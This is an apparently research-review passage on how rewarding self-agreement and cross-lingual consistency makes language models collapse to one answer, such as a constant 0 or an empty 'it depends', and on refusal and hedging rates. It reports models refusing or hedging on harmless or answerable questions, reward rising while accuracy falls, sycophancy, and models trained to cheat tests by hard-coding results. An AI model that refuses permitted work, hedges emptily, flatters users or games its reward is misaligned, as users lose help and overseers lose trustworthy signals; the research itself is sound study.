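A persona, an instruction to answer as a particular sort of person, can have a similar effect. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models how people from various groups would classify a text. Adding a persona raised refusals on the offensiveness task from zero to 17% for Qwen1.5-32B and from about 9% to 23% for Llama 3 8B. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black persona, 12.3% for a white one and 4.2% for an able-bodied one. The researchers conclude that the choice of model matters most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Several newer models, including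 Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.2 3B, almost never refused.

The trolley experiment shows the same effect on moral questions. Llama 2 picked a side in 93% of its answers without a persona, but in only 17% when it answered as a woman and 11% when it answered as a man. GPT-4o stayed above 90% in all three conditions.

### When it is right not to take a side

A model can be right to hedge often, because some questions leave out facts that the answer depends on. The question about Daniel doesn't mention whether the stranger could have waited safely alone, or whether Daniel called his friend. A model that calls him wrong is making assumptions about these facts.

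Legal questions often omit the jurisdiction. Suppose a tenant asks, without naming a state, whether a landlord who took 18 days to return a deposit broke the law. The right answer is yes in a state with a 14-day limit and no in a state with a 21-day limit. If tenants are evenly divided between two such states, answering "yes" in every language would be fully consistent but wrong for half of them. An answer that explains the difference would be right for all of them.

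Two people who know all the facts of a situation can still disagree about how much a promise to a friend should yield to a stranger's needs. *Who Gets the Kidney?* lists several reasons why people hesitate over such choices, including conflicting moral considerations, options that are hard to tell apart, and reluctance to decide other people's fates. *Jagged Judges* treats hedging, and even refusal, as a reasonable response to political prompts that don't commit the user to a side, such as a question about whether the model would support a given position. But if the user asks for a persuasive essay, a balanced survey doesn't fulfill the request.

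Models do not reliably recognize when to abstain. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark AbstentionBench, on which even leading models struggled to abstain from unanswerable questions. It also cites a factual test in which Llama-3.1-405B had the lowest rate of invented answers but wrongly refused 57% of answerable questions. Neither result concerns moral questions, but both suggest that a model's overall abstention rate is a poor guide to whether it abstains on the right questions.

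### Telling a conditional answer from an empty hedge

A conditional answer about Daniel might be: "If the stranger could have waited safely alone, Daniel was wrong to break his promise. If leaving would have put the stranger in danger, he was right to stay." An empty hedge might be: "People see promises differently, and much depends on the circumstances." Neither gives an unconditional verdict, but only the first helps someone who knows what happened on the road judge whether Daniel was right.

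A simple way to tell them apart is to supply the missing fact and ask again.

| Fact added to the question | A conditional answer becomes | An empty hedge becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger had a working phone and a warm, safe place to wait | "Wrong" | "Much depends on the circumstances" |
| It was freezing and the stranger had no phone | "Permissible" | "Much depends on the circumstances" |
| The stranger's car was blue | The same conditional answer as before | "Much depends on the circumstances" |

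The tester needs facts that point in both directions, because a model that replies "wrong" to every longer version of the story would pass a test that only added facts making "wrong" the correct answer. The irrelevant fact helps the tester detect a model that changes its answer whenever the user adds anything. This is a real risk, at least when models act as graders. In *Jagged Judges*, a request to reconsider, with no new information, changed between 12% and 41% of yes-or-no labels, depending on the task.

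Some empty hedges look conditional. A model that replies "It depends on whether the stranger was safe" names a relevant fact but doesn't give a verdict for either case. The tester can tell the model that he was safe, and if it replies that the answer also depends on how the friend felt, the tester can supply that too. If the model finds a new condition every time, its hedges are still empty, even if each one sounds specific.

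When people disagree about values rather than facts, the tester can supply a rule instead. If the tester tells a model to assume that only an emergency excuses a broken promise, and that the stranger was in no danger, the model should conclude that Daniel was wrong. It can do so without endorsing the rule. The same procedure works for the late deposit, where the tester supplies the missing name of the state.

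Running the test in every language can also reveal when the same hedge hides conflicting verdicts. None of the hedging rates above come from such a test, so they don't show what share of the hedges were empty.

### The case for and against neutrality

Anthropic defends neutrality on political questions as a way of respecting users. It argues that a model interferes with people's ability to form their own judgments when it favors one side, whether by arguing more persuasively for that side or by refusing to engage with the other. It therefore wants its models to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to avoid volunteering political opinions. This argument supports explaining the competing views well rather than refusing to answer, which Anthropic counts as a possible sign of bias. It also applies more naturally to a national controversy than to a request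 for advice about a broken promise.

One objection to neutrality is that it withholds help. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 599 people rated an AI system's correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. They were most satisfied with correct answers, and more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they recognized that the wrong answers were less accurate. An explanation made refusals more acceptable when they were rare but not when they were frequent. The questions were factual and excluded politics, so people might be more forgiving of a model that won't judge Daniel. Satisfaction is also a doubtful guide, since relying on it would mean preferring a confident mistake to a justified refusal.

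An answer can seem neutral while favoring a side. Noels and colleagues tested for this by checking whether a model's description of a political figure left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. The Chinese model Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted such details about them. Its short answers may account for some of the omissions, and the researchers had few Chinese figures to compare. Refusals can also be selective. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and GPT-5.2 refused 17.8% of the English prompts that mentioned a "Black person". But *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested politically sensitive requests and found that each model refused at similar rates whichever country the request concerned.

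Hedging also takes a position when the question isn't really contested. Saying "it depends" about a landlord who keeps a deposit for no reason treats his conduct as defensible. A conditional answer avoids much of this problem because it lets the user choose the values and explains what follows from them. It doesn't avoid all of it, because someone still has to decide which conditions to mention.

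A developer's policy on neutrality also affects how a model behaves before agreement training begins. Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to encourage traits such as discussing different perspectives on abortion or gun control without taking sides. A model trained this way may already hedge on such questions in most of its samples. If so, an agreement reward would reinforce the hedging, whether the hedges are conditional or empty.

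## Collapse to one answer when models are rewarded for agreeing with themselves

The clearest cases of collapse under an agreement reward come from single-language training on mathematics and science, not from moral or legal questions. These experiments usually reward the model by majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and each response earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers keep the correct answers out of training and use them to check whether accuracy rises along with the reward.

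### Correct working followed by the answer 0

The model mentioned earlier that answers 0 to unrelated problems is Qwen2.5-3B. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, researchers trained it on about a thousand science questions, with 16 votes on each. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps. At step 846, when asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel turning against friction, and again answered 0. Since all its responses agreed, they earned the full reward.

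*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar case from mathematics. The problem is to find the sum of the numerator and denominator of a nested fraction. A model trained with majority voting simplifies the fraction to 109/33, adds the two numbers to get 142, and then gives the value as 0.

In these examples, the model can still solve the problem. The vote counts only final answers, so it doesn't directly reward or penalize the steps that lead to them. A model can answer 0 to any question, while 142 fits this question and few others.

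Whether majority voting helps depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, improved. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Majority voting improved the Llama base model when it was first trained on solutions with the full reasoning written out, and the gains were larger when it was also trained on 52 billion tokens (word pieces) of mathematical text. Training it on the same problems without the reasoning didn't help under majority voting.

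### Training strengthens the answer the model already favors

He et al. attribute both the early gains and the later losses to what they call sharpening. Under the conditions described earlier, majority voting makes a model converge on the answer it gave most often at the start. In their idealized update, the odds of that answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ with each update, where $\beta$ is the strength of the reference penalty. With $\beta$ at 1, a leading answer that starts at 40% reaches 64%, 83% and 93% after one, two and three updates.

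Rewarding self-agreement helps when the model's most common answer is correct, because a model that was right 40% of the time becomes right nearly every time. When the most common answer is wrong, training eliminates the correct answers that the model used to give occasionally.

He et al. tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confident text instead of a vote. On 22 of the problems, the model's most likely answer stayed the same, right or wrong, and became more likely. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

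Training had less predictable effects on problems outside the training set. The researchers trained the model separately on each of six problems where the highest-reward response was usually wrong, yet its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. They attribute this to sharpening, which they say spreads to other problems and improves answers wherever the model's confidence is a good guide to correctness.

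In the theory, the idealized update does not change the relative probabilities of the responses that end in the leading answer. A model could therefore give the same final answer every time and still word its responses in many different ways. If "it depends" were the leading answer about Daniel, training could remove the verdicts while the model's hedges still looked quite different from one another.

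### How soon collapse comes and what it looks like

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority voting on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three competition benchmarks, it at first matched or outperformed a model trained with the correct answers. With more training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They then varied the sampling temperature, batch size, reference penalty and number of samples for five different rewards, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Even with all the stabilizing choices combined, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

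The starting model affects the timing of collapse more than these settings do. He et al. tracked how often the majority-vote reward matched the reward an answer key would have given. This rate collapsed by step 40 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and was near zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% throughout for a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The form of the failure depends on what the reward measures:

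| What earns the reward | How the model fails |
|---|---|
| Matching the most common final answer | Accuracy declines gradually |
| Confidence at each step, compared with a random choice of words (self-certainty) | Accuracy declines gradually |
| A high probability for the response as a whole | Responses become very short |
| Low average uncertainty across the response | The model repeats itself |

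The second row is disputed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, including on the mathematics model that did well with majority voting.

An agreement reward that compares positions across languages most resembles the first row. A developer who also rewarded highly probable responses would likely encourage refusals, because "I can't help with that" is short and nearly always worded the same way.

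More training data made collapse more likely. He et al. trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the reward rose without a matching rise in accuracy. When they repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

Training on a small set of problems did not cause collapse, even when the majority votes were wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always incorrect. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was right, yet the model improved on two competition benchmarks. They suggest that the model memorizes answers to a few problems without changing its general behavior. Supporting this, training on 512 problems moved the model's output probabilities about twice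 as far from the original ones as training on 32 did.

For moral questions, this suggests that training on a few dozen dilemmas is less likely to make a model hedge about everything, but the model could still learn to always hedge on those dilemmas. If it mostly hedges about Daniel at the start, it would probably end up always hedging about him.

### How one answer spreads across unrelated questions

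Sharpening alone can't explain the answer 0. A model that has just calculated 68.4 grams probably wasn't answering 0 most of the time before training, and 0 is even less likely to have been its most common answer to many unrelated problems. Sharpening also acts on each problem separately, so it doesn't explain why more problems make things worse.

Ding tries to explain both with the model described earlier, in which each problem has its own leaning and all problems share a common one. In this model, adding problems gives each one a smaller share of the training signal, so its answer takes longer to become fixed. The shared leaning grows as fast as before, so it has longer to grow before that happens.

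A problem is vulnerable to collapse only while the model gives both possible answers a substantial probability, which with three samples per vote means between 21% and 79%. Within that range, a small push towards one answer on all problems makes the next push stronger, while outside it the push fades.

The theory gives a critical number of problems, above which all of them end up with the same answer:

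$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)}$$

$\lambda$ is again the strength of the shared leaning's effect on each problem. $F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$ is the push towards the leading answer from the earlier example. $F_0$ is its value at the start of training, and $F^*$ is its value at $p = 79\%$, the edge of the vulnerable range. The constant 2.6 comes from a fit to simulations.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the leading answer to each problem starts at 62%. Then $F_0$ is 0.058, $F^*$ is 0.096, and $N_c$ is about 510. In Ding's simulations with these values, the threshold was 536 problems. Above it, the reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance with two answers. The threshold is very sensitive to the coupling $\lambda$, and fell from 5,750 problems to 60 as Ding raised $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28.

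When every problem started outside the vulnerable range, the simulated model never collapsed, however many problems there were. Contested moral questions are at risk of collapse because a model divided between a hedge and a verdict is inside that range.

Ding tested the role of the shared leaning with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding trained the network briefly on correct answers, then on the majority vote among its own answers. The ordinary version often collapsed to one answer for every input, more often when there were more training problems.

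In a second version, Ding ran the network on each input both as given and with its two halves swapped, and used the difference between the two outputs. Swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer to this task. Any bias towards one answer appears in both outputs and cancels, so this network has essentially no shared leaning, and it never collapsed. When Ding added an artificial shared bias, collapse returned, and almost every run collapsed when the bias was strong enough. This is good evidence that the shared leaning causes collapse in this network, because Ding removed and restored it while leaving the rest of the network largely the same.

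A developer could rule out a constant "yes" by asking both whether Daniel was wrong to break his promise and whether he was right to, and requiring opposite answers. But "it depends" is a reasonable reply to both questions, so a model that always hedged would still satisfy the requirement.

Ding also tried a bonus for giving a balanced mix of answers. The bonus stopped the network from answering every question the same way, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network settled on another pattern that kept the two answers balanced but was unrelated to the sums.

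Ding did not test any pretrained language model, and describes doing so as the most important next step. The theory also predicted the small Transformer's outcomes poorly. Predictions based on the network before it was trained on votes were correct in 71% of cases, no better than predicting collapse every time. They ranked the riskier runs above the safer ones but underestimated the risk of collapse. One network had essentially no problems in the vulnerable range, according to the theory, but still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

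### Agreement across different versions of a prompt

Zhang and colleagues tried something close to asking the same question in Hindi and English, but within a single language. They had another model rephrase each mathematics question, then used the majority answer to the rephrased question as the target for the original, and vice versa. They reasoned that requiring answers to match across phrasings would make it harder for a model to earn the reward with an arbitrary answer.

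This kept training stable on one collection of 7,500 questions, where training with ordinary majority voting collapsed. On another collection of about 14,000, training with this method collapsed too. After training on the larger collection with this method, Qwen3-4B-Base answered 76% of a set of school-mathematics questions correctly, compared with 64% after ordinary majority voting and 85% after training with correct answers.

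Zhang and colleagues suggest that the questions in the first collection are easier to rephrase in varied ways. Another possible reason, based on Ding's theory, is that the second collection is almost twice as large. The collections also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Cross-checking answers between phrasings may also have contributed less than the extra phrasings did. On the smaller collection, Qwen3-8B-Base reached 93.7% on school mathematics with cross-checking, 93.5% when it trained on both phrasings with ordinary majority voting, and 89.8% when it trained on only the original questions. A model that answers 0 to everything also answers 0 to every rephrased or translated question, so cross-checking doesn't penalize it once it has collapsed.

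A different method avoids the feedback loop by fixing the target in advance. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) wanted models to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. For example, a user might mention a preference for a wrong answer, which can lead the model to agree (sycophancy), or use a role-play to disguise a harmful request (a jailbreak). They recorded the model's response to the plain question, then trained it to give the same response to the altered one. A variant trained the model's internal activations to match instead of its words.

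Both variants reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Gemma models. Training on the responses did so without lowering scores on a general knowledge test, and worked better than the activation variant against jailbreaks. Teaching a model to refuse disguised harmful requests could also teach it to refuse harmless ones that look similar. To limit this, Irpan and colleagues chose their training settings partly by how often the model still answered benign requests.

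The model generates its targets before training and makes one pass through them, so changes in its answers during training can't alter the targets. But the method assumes that the response to the plain prompt is good. A developer could apply it across languages by copying the English responses into Arabic and Hindi. If the English response about Daniel were an empty hedge, the model would learn to give that hedge in those languages too.

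Consistency training can also make sycophancy worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. Some cheated on tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected results. Others gave harmful advice on many subjects after training on a narrow one. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems, and also confirmed incorrect ones.

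Two of the consistency training methods reduced cheating in 80% of runs, and two reduced the broader harmful behavior in about three quarters. But sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. These figures don't show how large the reductions were.

The seven methods include both methods that Irpan and colleagues used successfully against sycophancy. The two studies used different models and questions, and Africa and Mani's models had been taught to be sycophantic, so it isn't clear why the results disagree. Africa and Mani's general explanation is that consistency training tends to remove behavior that changes easily with the prompt and to strengthen behavior that doesn't. By that explanation, if a model says "it depends" however a user phrases the question, the training would tend to strengthen that response.

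Africa and Mani also prove a result about methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, selection increases misalignment, and increases it further with more samples. If they are less likely to be misaligned, the effect reverses. The same reasoning applies to hedging. Before training, a developer could sample answers to each question, score them by agreement, and check whether the hedges score higher than the verdicts, as they did when the model hedged about Daniel 40% of the time.

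That check would miss some effects. Africa and Mani found that training models on their own responses, without selecting among them, accounted for much of the reduction in cheating and broad harmful behavior. Selection did contribute to the rise in sycophancy.

### Why a hedge is harder to notice than a zero

A reader can see the error in the sucrose response, because the model calculates 68.4 grams and then answers 0. But a collapsed response about Daniel might mention the promise, the stranger and the missed move, and conclude that it depends. Each step would seem to follow from the last, so a reader would notice the problem only by looking at the model's answers to other cases.

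He et al. detected collapse by comparing the reward with accuracy. Contested moral questions have no accuracy figure, so a developer sees only that agreement is rising, which would also happen if training were succeeding. The developer could add some clear-cut cases with known answers, but a model might collapse on the contested questions before it collapses on the clear-cut ones.

In mathematics, a model's most common answer is often correct, so strengthening it raises accuracy for a while. There is also less reason to expect that early gain with questions about Daniel, because a hedge may be the most common answer simply because earlier training discouraged the model from taking sides, whether or not his case is unclear.

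Models may collapse to hedging more easily than to the answer 0. The science model had to change a lot before it answered 0 to a question about sucrose, while many models already hedge on a large share of moral questions. Sharpening would strengthen hedging on the questions where it is already the most likely answer, and a leaning shared across questions could then spread hedging to the rest. This prediction follows from the two theories, but the experiments behind them don't test it.

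Other differences could make collapse into hedging slower or less likely. A program can match one 0 with another exactly, but a judge has to decide whether two hedges match, and a strict judge could reject many of them. Most of the models that collapsed were also small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and many had not been trained as assistants. Larger models with more prior training might go longer without collapsing, as the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did.

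The size threshold may not transfer either. Elhady and colleagues trained on 1,000 questions, well above the 512 at which He and colleagues saw consistent failure, and accuracy still rose in most languages. But their questions had numerical answers, and a hedge could not be rewarded.

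## What cross-lingual consistency training has done to accuracy and refusals

Training a model to give consistent answers across languages has often made it more accurate on questions with known answers, but some runs raised consistency and lowered accuracy. Nearly all of these results come from mathematics, factual recall and multiple-choice exams. Safety training provides a different kind of evidence, because the model is often meant to refuse in every language.

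### Gains on school mathematics

Elhady and colleagues tested their models on 250 school mathematics problems that human translators had put into ten languages. Consistency training, which used no correct answers, raised average accuracy from 33.1% to 40.9% for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 44.2% to 59.3% for one with 7 billion, and from 55.2% to 76.9% for one with 14 billion. Accuracy fell in a few languages, including English for the smallest model (from 52.4% to 50.3%) and Swahili for the 7-billion model (from 19.8% to 17.6%).

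Sharpening within each language would account for only part of this. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 points when the researchers rewarded answers only for matching other answers in the same language, 15.4 when they pooled all the languages, and 16.8 when every language had to match the English answers. The smallest model's gains differed less, at 5.6, 7.8 and 7.3 points respectively. Even so, a single answer from the trained version was right 40.9% of the time, compared with 37.7% for a majority vote over 32 answers from the untrained one.

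Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematical ability. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model solved 44.0% of the Russian problems, slightly fewer than the smallest model. After training, it solved 88.4%. The model seems unlikely to have learned that much mathematics from 1,000 unlabeled questions. More likely, it could already solve many of these problems, but something specific to its Russian responses was lowering its score.

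Agreement tends to favor correct answers, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the model is usually more confident when it is right. They measured Qwen2.5-14B's uncertainty on exam questions as the entropy of its probabilities over the answer options. Entropy averaged 0.41 on questions the model got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. So when training combines the languages, the ones in which the model is confident outweigh the ones in which it is guessing.

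This mechanism is less reassuring in Daniel's case. If earlier training has taught a model to hedge consistently in English while its Hindi answers vary between "permissible" and "wrong", the English hedge would be the confident answer. Combining the languages would then carry the hedge into Hindi, though nobody has tested this.

### When consistency rises and accuracy falls

Much of the other evidence comes from MMMLU, a set of exam questions, each with four lettered options, translated by people into 14 languages. Researchers usually measure consistency on it with RankC, which scores how similarly a model ranks the same options in two languages.

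Liu and colleagues' method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), trains a model to rank candidate answers the same way in every language, without using labels for the correct answer. When they trained five models jointly on 12 languages, consistency rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points, and average accuracy rose in English and in the other languages.

The results were worse when they paired English with Swahili, one of the languages in which their models did worst. DCO has a setting that determines how far each language moves towards the other. Consistency started at 49.37, and all three versions of the setting raised it:

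| Which language stays closer to its original answers | Consistency after training | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.21 | −4.80 | +2.29 |
| Swahili | 59.50 | −11.74 | +0.18 |
| English | 56.59 | Slightly up | +4.24 |

Holding Swahili fixed moved the English answers towards the Swahili ones, even though the model was much weaker in Swahili. About 34% of the English responses changed, compared with 19% when English was held fixed. The setting with the highest consistency also did the most damage.

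Another method, CALM, asks the model the same question in several languages and treats the most common answer as the preferred one. Wherever the model answered differently, CALM trains it to prefer the common answer in that language. It does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. In Liu and colleagues' tests, CALM raised the consistency of Llama3.1-8B by 3.0 points, but accuracy fell by 2.2 points in English and 5.0 in the other languages. The researchers attribute the drop to unreliable answers in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, in which most of their models do no better than chance. This can't be the whole explanation, since they left both languages out of their 12-language experiment.

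The votes seem to be unreliable more generally. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B and Aya-Expanse-8B) and three benchmarks, using the same data splits and prompts throughout. Between 39% and 60% of the answers that CALM selected as preferred were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. CALM's gains in consistency were small. On MMMLU, Gemma3 and Aya each became slightly more consistent and slightly less accurate.

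A method that trains other languages to follow the English answer had more erratic effects. Training Gemma3 on English and one other language at a time raised its consistency on MMMLU by 5.3 points but lowered its accuracy by 3.8. With Qwen2.5, consistency fell by 7.9 points and accuracy by 11.3. On factual sentence completions, the same method raised Qwen2.5's consistency by 17.7 points and its accuracy by 13.4. Qi and colleagues think a model learns more from preferring one answer to another when the answers are names, such as "Rome", than when they are multiple-choice letters.

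DCO did best in this comparison too. It raised consistency for every model on every benchmark, and accuracy rose in every case when the researchers trained all the languages together. Greater consistency therefore doesn't have to lower accuracy, but it can come with almost no gain in accuracy. On MMMLU, Gemma3's consistency rose by 11.6 points and its accuracy by only 0.8.

### Agreement on wrong answers

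In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, on about 56,000 facts in 12 languages. Among the questions a model answered the same way in every language, they counted right and wrong answers separately, because average accuracy doesn't show whether languages are converging on correct answers or on shared mistakes.

On new facts of the same kind, most of the added agreement was on correct answers. With DCO, the share of facts that Qwen2.5 got right in all 12 languages rose by 6.5 points, and the share it got consistently wrong rose by 1.3.

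The pattern reversed on Global-MMLU, an exam benchmark unlike the training data. After GRPO training, OLMo 2 was right in every language on 4.0% of questions, up from 3.8%, and consistently wrong on 2.5%, up from 1.0%. Its accuracy hardly changed. After Qwen2.5 was trained with CM-Align, which uses English as its reference, full agreement on correct answers also rose by 0.2 points, but full agreement on wrong answers rose by 2.8. The model's accuracy fell by 2.0 points in widely used languages and 3.2 in the others.

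These changes are small and come from one benchmark. But the GRPO result is a reason to doubt that an answer key solves the problem. The model was rewarded only for correct answers about facts, yet it made more of the same mistakes across languages on exam questions. Von Rad and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a model may come to express false or biased associations more consistently.

Another test had the models write the answer without seeing any options. DCO had made Qwen2.5 rank options more consistently, but its accuracy on these questions was almost unchanged (−0.6 points in languages it had trained on and +0.1 in others). GRPO, which trained the model on answers it had generated, raised accuracy by 9.4 and 8.2 points respectively. A model can thus learn to rank options more consistently across languages without getting better at writing its own answers.

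### A model that chose nearly the same letter every time

Qi and colleagues observed one clear collapse in a cross-lingual test involving INCLINE, a method that adjusts a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its parameters. INCLINE uses matrices fitted on parallel texts to move the activations for a weaker language towards those for English.

They fitted these matrices on factual sentences and then tested Aya on MMMLU. Its consistency rose by 26.5 points, but its accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. Aya now chose nearly the same letter for every question. Qi and colleagues call this "degenerate consistency", and it closely resembles answering 0 to unrelated science problems.

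This is the cross-lingual result most similar to a model that says "it depends" to everyone. It shows that a collapsed model can gain far more on a consistency score than most successful training does. It is weaker evidence about the risk that rewarding agreement causes collapse, because no one rewarded Aya for agreeing. The same procedure also had negligible effects on Qwen2.5 and Gemma3.

### Why these tests could not detect hedging

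None of these exam results shows whether consistency training makes a model hedge more. In most of the tests, the evaluator records the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability, and the model doesn't write a reply. A model that would answer "it depends" in conversation is still recorded as choosing one of the options. In Elhady and colleagues' experiments, the model does write out its reasoning, but a program then searches it for a number. The absence of hedging from these results is therefore not evidence that an agreement reward is safe to use on questions like Daniel's.

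The effects of consistency training also seem to depend on the form of the answer. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on only 390 microeconomics questions, and its consistency rose by about 11 points on other exam subjects, including anatomy and mathematics. All of these questions had four lettered options. When Qi and colleagues trained models to complete factual sentences instead, consistency on the exam hardly changed, whereas training with DCO on commonsense questions with lettered options raised it by 4.0 to 7.2 points. If gains carry over poorly from completed sentences to lettered options, there is little reason to expect results with lettered options to hold for a paragraph about a broken promise.

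Qi and colleagues ran one test with open answers. It used 500 questions about everyday life in different cultures, and the prompts didn't name a country, so the right answer can vary by language. In their example, most people asked about tipping in restaurants would answer yes in English and no in Japanese. After DCO training on other tasks, the models' answers became more similar across languages by almost every measure. Accuracy usually changed little, but it fell by 4.3 points for Gemma3 in languages other than English.

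A model could have hedged here, for instance by saying that tipping customs vary. This would have lowered its accuracy, because a correct answer had to match one of the accepted answers, and raised its similarity score if the model gave the same reply in every language. Copying a specific wrong answer from English would have had the same two effects. The researchers did not report hedges separately, so the drop for Gemma3 could reflect either hedging or copied errors.

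Consistency training did not erase legitimate differences between languages when the answer options were fixed. Qi and colleagues used DCO to train a version of Qwen2.5 on facts that are the same everywhere, then tested it on questions whose correct answers differ between English and Chinese or between English and Persian. Accuracy changed by less than two points in all three languages. This is mildly encouraging for legal questions whose answers depend on the jurisdiction. The result would be more encouraging if the training had included questions whose answers differ, because the consistency objective would then have pushed directly against the correct answers.

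### Safety training, where a shared refusal is often correct

If a user asks how to build a bomb, a developer wants the model to refuse in every language. Many models refuse such requests in English but comply in languages with less training data. In *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by making the model represent translations of a prompt in the same way, so that safety training in English affects the other languages too.

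Their method adds a consistency loss to ordinary training such as DPO. (A loss is a quantity that training tries to reduce.) The model reads a prompt in $m$ languages, and the program takes one vector of internal activations for each, passes it through a learned linear map and scales it to length 1. It then computes the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_m$ of the matrix that these vectors form, which measure how far the vectors share a direction. The loss for that prompt is

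$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\sigma_1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{\sigma_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is a constant. With ten languages, if all the vectors are perpendicular to each other, every singular value is 1 and the loss is high. If they all point the same way, $\sigma_1$ is about 3.16, the rest are 0, and the loss is as low as it can be.

The results were large. Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on English safety data and tested it on prompts it had not seen, in ten languages. The table gives the percentage of safe responses in four of them:

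| Language | Before training | After DPO in English | After DPO with the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| Bengali | 53 | 71 | 95 |
| Swahili | 6 | 7 | 93 |
| Kurdish | 12 | 17 | 97 |

The chance that responses in two languages had the same label, safe or unsafe, rose from 0.50 before training to 0.97 afterward. For Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 0.74 to 0.999. On a separate set of attacks, the average success rate against Qwen2.5 fell from 17.3% to 0.7% in five of the training languages and from 8.1% to 0.5% in five languages not used in training.

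Some of the very low starting figures should be read with caution. After training with a rival method called MPO, Qwen2.5 gave safe responses to only 4% of the Swahili prompts in the first test, yet only 0.3% of the Swahili attacks succeeded in the second. The gap seems too wide to be explained by the different prompts alone. Perhaps the two tests classify unintelligible replies differently.

A more serious limitation is that a model could reach these scores by refusing everything, since refusing a harmful prompt counts as a safe response. Ruling this out requires the trained model's refusal rate on harmless prompts in each language, which the main text of the paper doesn't report.

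The loss itself would not prevent such an outcome. It compares the translations of one prompt at a time, so it would be just as low if the model represented every prompt, harmful or harmless, the same way. The agreement rewards have the same weakness, except that they compare the model's answers rather than its internal activations.

Bu and colleagues' models did not go that far, since they could still answer exam questions. Qwen2.5's score on an English exam benchmark stayed at about 76%. Its average across languages on a multilingual version fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. But exam questions rarely look dangerous, so a model could keep its exam scores and still refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question in Swahili about how to kill weeds.

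The researchers also found that applying the loss to the last layer of Qwen2.5 gave high safety and agreement but lowered multilingual exam scores, while applying it to somewhat earlier layers raised those scores.

### How far refusals spread without a consistency objective

Refusals can spread between languages even when nobody trains the model for consistency across them. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. They then used DPO to train it back in, using harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal as the preferred response and a compliant answer as the rejected one.

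Training the 8-billion-parameter model on English alone reduced its rate of harmful responses from 75% to 1% in English and from 54% to 6% in Latvian. Transfer from Latvian to English was much weaker, and training on Latvian alone lowered the English rate only to 35%. The 70-billion-parameter model benefited more from training on all 12 languages. It gave harmful responses to 20% of the Slovenian prompts after English-only training, compared with 1.5% after training on all 12.

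A model may therefore already tend to refuse in many languages when agreement training on moral questions begins, even if its developers trained it to refuse only in English. This would matter only if the tendency extended to harmless moral questions, and Krasnodębska and colleagues' results concern harmful prompts.

They did give the models 50 harmless prompts in each language, including requests for opinions, and another language model rated the responses for fluency and linguistic correctness. A polite, grammatical refusal could score well on both, so these ratings can't show whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests. The main text gives no refusal rate for these prompts. Scores on a multilingual exam fell only slightly, but exam scores have the same weakness as evidence here as in Bu and colleagues' study.

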